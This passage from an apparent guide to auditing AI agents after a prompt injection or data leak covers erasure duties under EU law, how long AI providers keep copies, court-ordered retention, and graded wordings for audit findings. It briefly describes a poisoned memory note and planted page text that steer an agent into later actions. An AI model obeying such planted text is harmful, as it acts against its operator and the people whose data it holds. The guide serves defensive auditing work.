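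In the EDPB report, which draws on replies from 764 organisations, regulators found that organisations had trouble deleting data from backups and that some used ineffective anonymisation instead of deletion. The law requires erasure "without undue delay", but the report does not specify what this means for backups, so the clinic has no fixed deadline for erasing data from its nightly copy.

Under a December 2024 EDPB opinion, an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone obtaining that data from it, through extraction or ordinary queries, is insignificant.

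Neither Article 17 nor this opinion requires output identical to that of a system that never processed the data. The legal duty is broader than a bitwise match because it covers copies outside the agent's context. It is also less strict, since an agent whose wording has changed slightly may contain no personal data. But if the remaining cache entries would let someone recover the diagnosis, the clinic would struggle to argue that it had erased the data.

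### How long providers keep their copies

The clinic can delete its own copies, but deleting the rest depends on other companies' terms. The table gives the main terms as of late 2026, taken from OpenAI, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*.

| Copy | Usual period |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Google's cached keys and values | Up to 24 hours |
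| Queries sent to Google Search by a Gemini agent | Up to 3 days |
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| Text sent to or from Anthropic's API | Deleted within 30 days |
| Text that Anthropic's safety systems flag as a violation | Up to 2 years |
| Data attached to feedback sent to Anthropic | 5 years |
| Conversations, files and search indexes stored with OpenAI | Until the customer deletes them |

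OpenAI's 30-minute cache setting is a minimum lifetime, so an auditor should use the 24-hour limit. Google Cloud moves cached keys and values to disk when memory runs short, unless the customer turns this off. Outside tools have their own policies, so the auditor has to check each one the agent called.

Anthropic has stricter terms for its most capable models. *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models, with a temporary exemption for some customers. Without that exemption, a clinic using Fable 5.2 can't report on 3 March that Anthropic's copy has been deleted.

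Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it needs data logs to detect attacks spread over several requests. OpenAI has developed an alternative that sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. Limited retention can also hinder an injection audit. If a poisoned memory note first causes trouble after six weeks, the provider's record of the original session will usually have expired, so the operator needs its own logs.

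If a nurse used a personal Claude account, the data might be kept longer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years, with identifying details removed, if the user allows training. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but not out of models already trained or training runs in progress.

Courts can override all these retention periods. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. OpenAI had to keep new logs until late September. An auditor who relied on the normal 30-day limit that summer could have wrongly reported that a copy no longer existed. The published terms show what should happen to a copy, but the auditor also needs the provider to confirm that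 no investigation or court order has extended the period.

### Wordings for an audit finding

These wordings for an injection run from weakest to strongest:

| Finding | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| "The operator reports that it deleted the planted text." | The operator's statement and the edited transcript |
| "We found no difference between the repaired agent and a clean one in 3,000 random trials." | Questions chosen by the auditor, matched seeds and a fresh copy of the saved state for each trial |
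| "The live context is bitwise identical to one rebuilt from the edited transcript." | Access to the live cache and a deterministic rebuild |
| "The operator restored the state from before step 5 and reran the agent on the clean page. The annex lists every later action we traced to the page, and whether anyone has reversed it." | The saved state, a complete input log, a seed fixed in advance, a record of which sessions read what, and the bank's and other recipients' records |

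For a secret, the findings have to cover copies and recipients:

| Finding | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| "The operator reports that it deleted the record from the transcript." | The operator's statement and the edited transcript |
| "We searched the systems in the annex on 3 March and found no copy." | Access to those systems and a search that covers summaries, saved caches and backups |
| "The operator deleted every copy we found on its own systems. The listed providers' copies should expire by 1 April." | Deletion logs, a log of outgoing requests, and the terms and account settings that applied on 2 March |
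| "Every listed copy is gone, and we found no access by anyone outside the annex." | Providers' confirmations of deletion, complete access logs for every copy, and evidence that other customers could not reach the cache |

The annex should give one of four results for each system: a copy found, none found, inconclusive or not examined. The last three should be separate because a system with no reported copy may not have passed a test. Sun and colleagues found sharing for 12 of the 28 models on OpenRouter, but only one of the other 16 passed. Eleven gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested.
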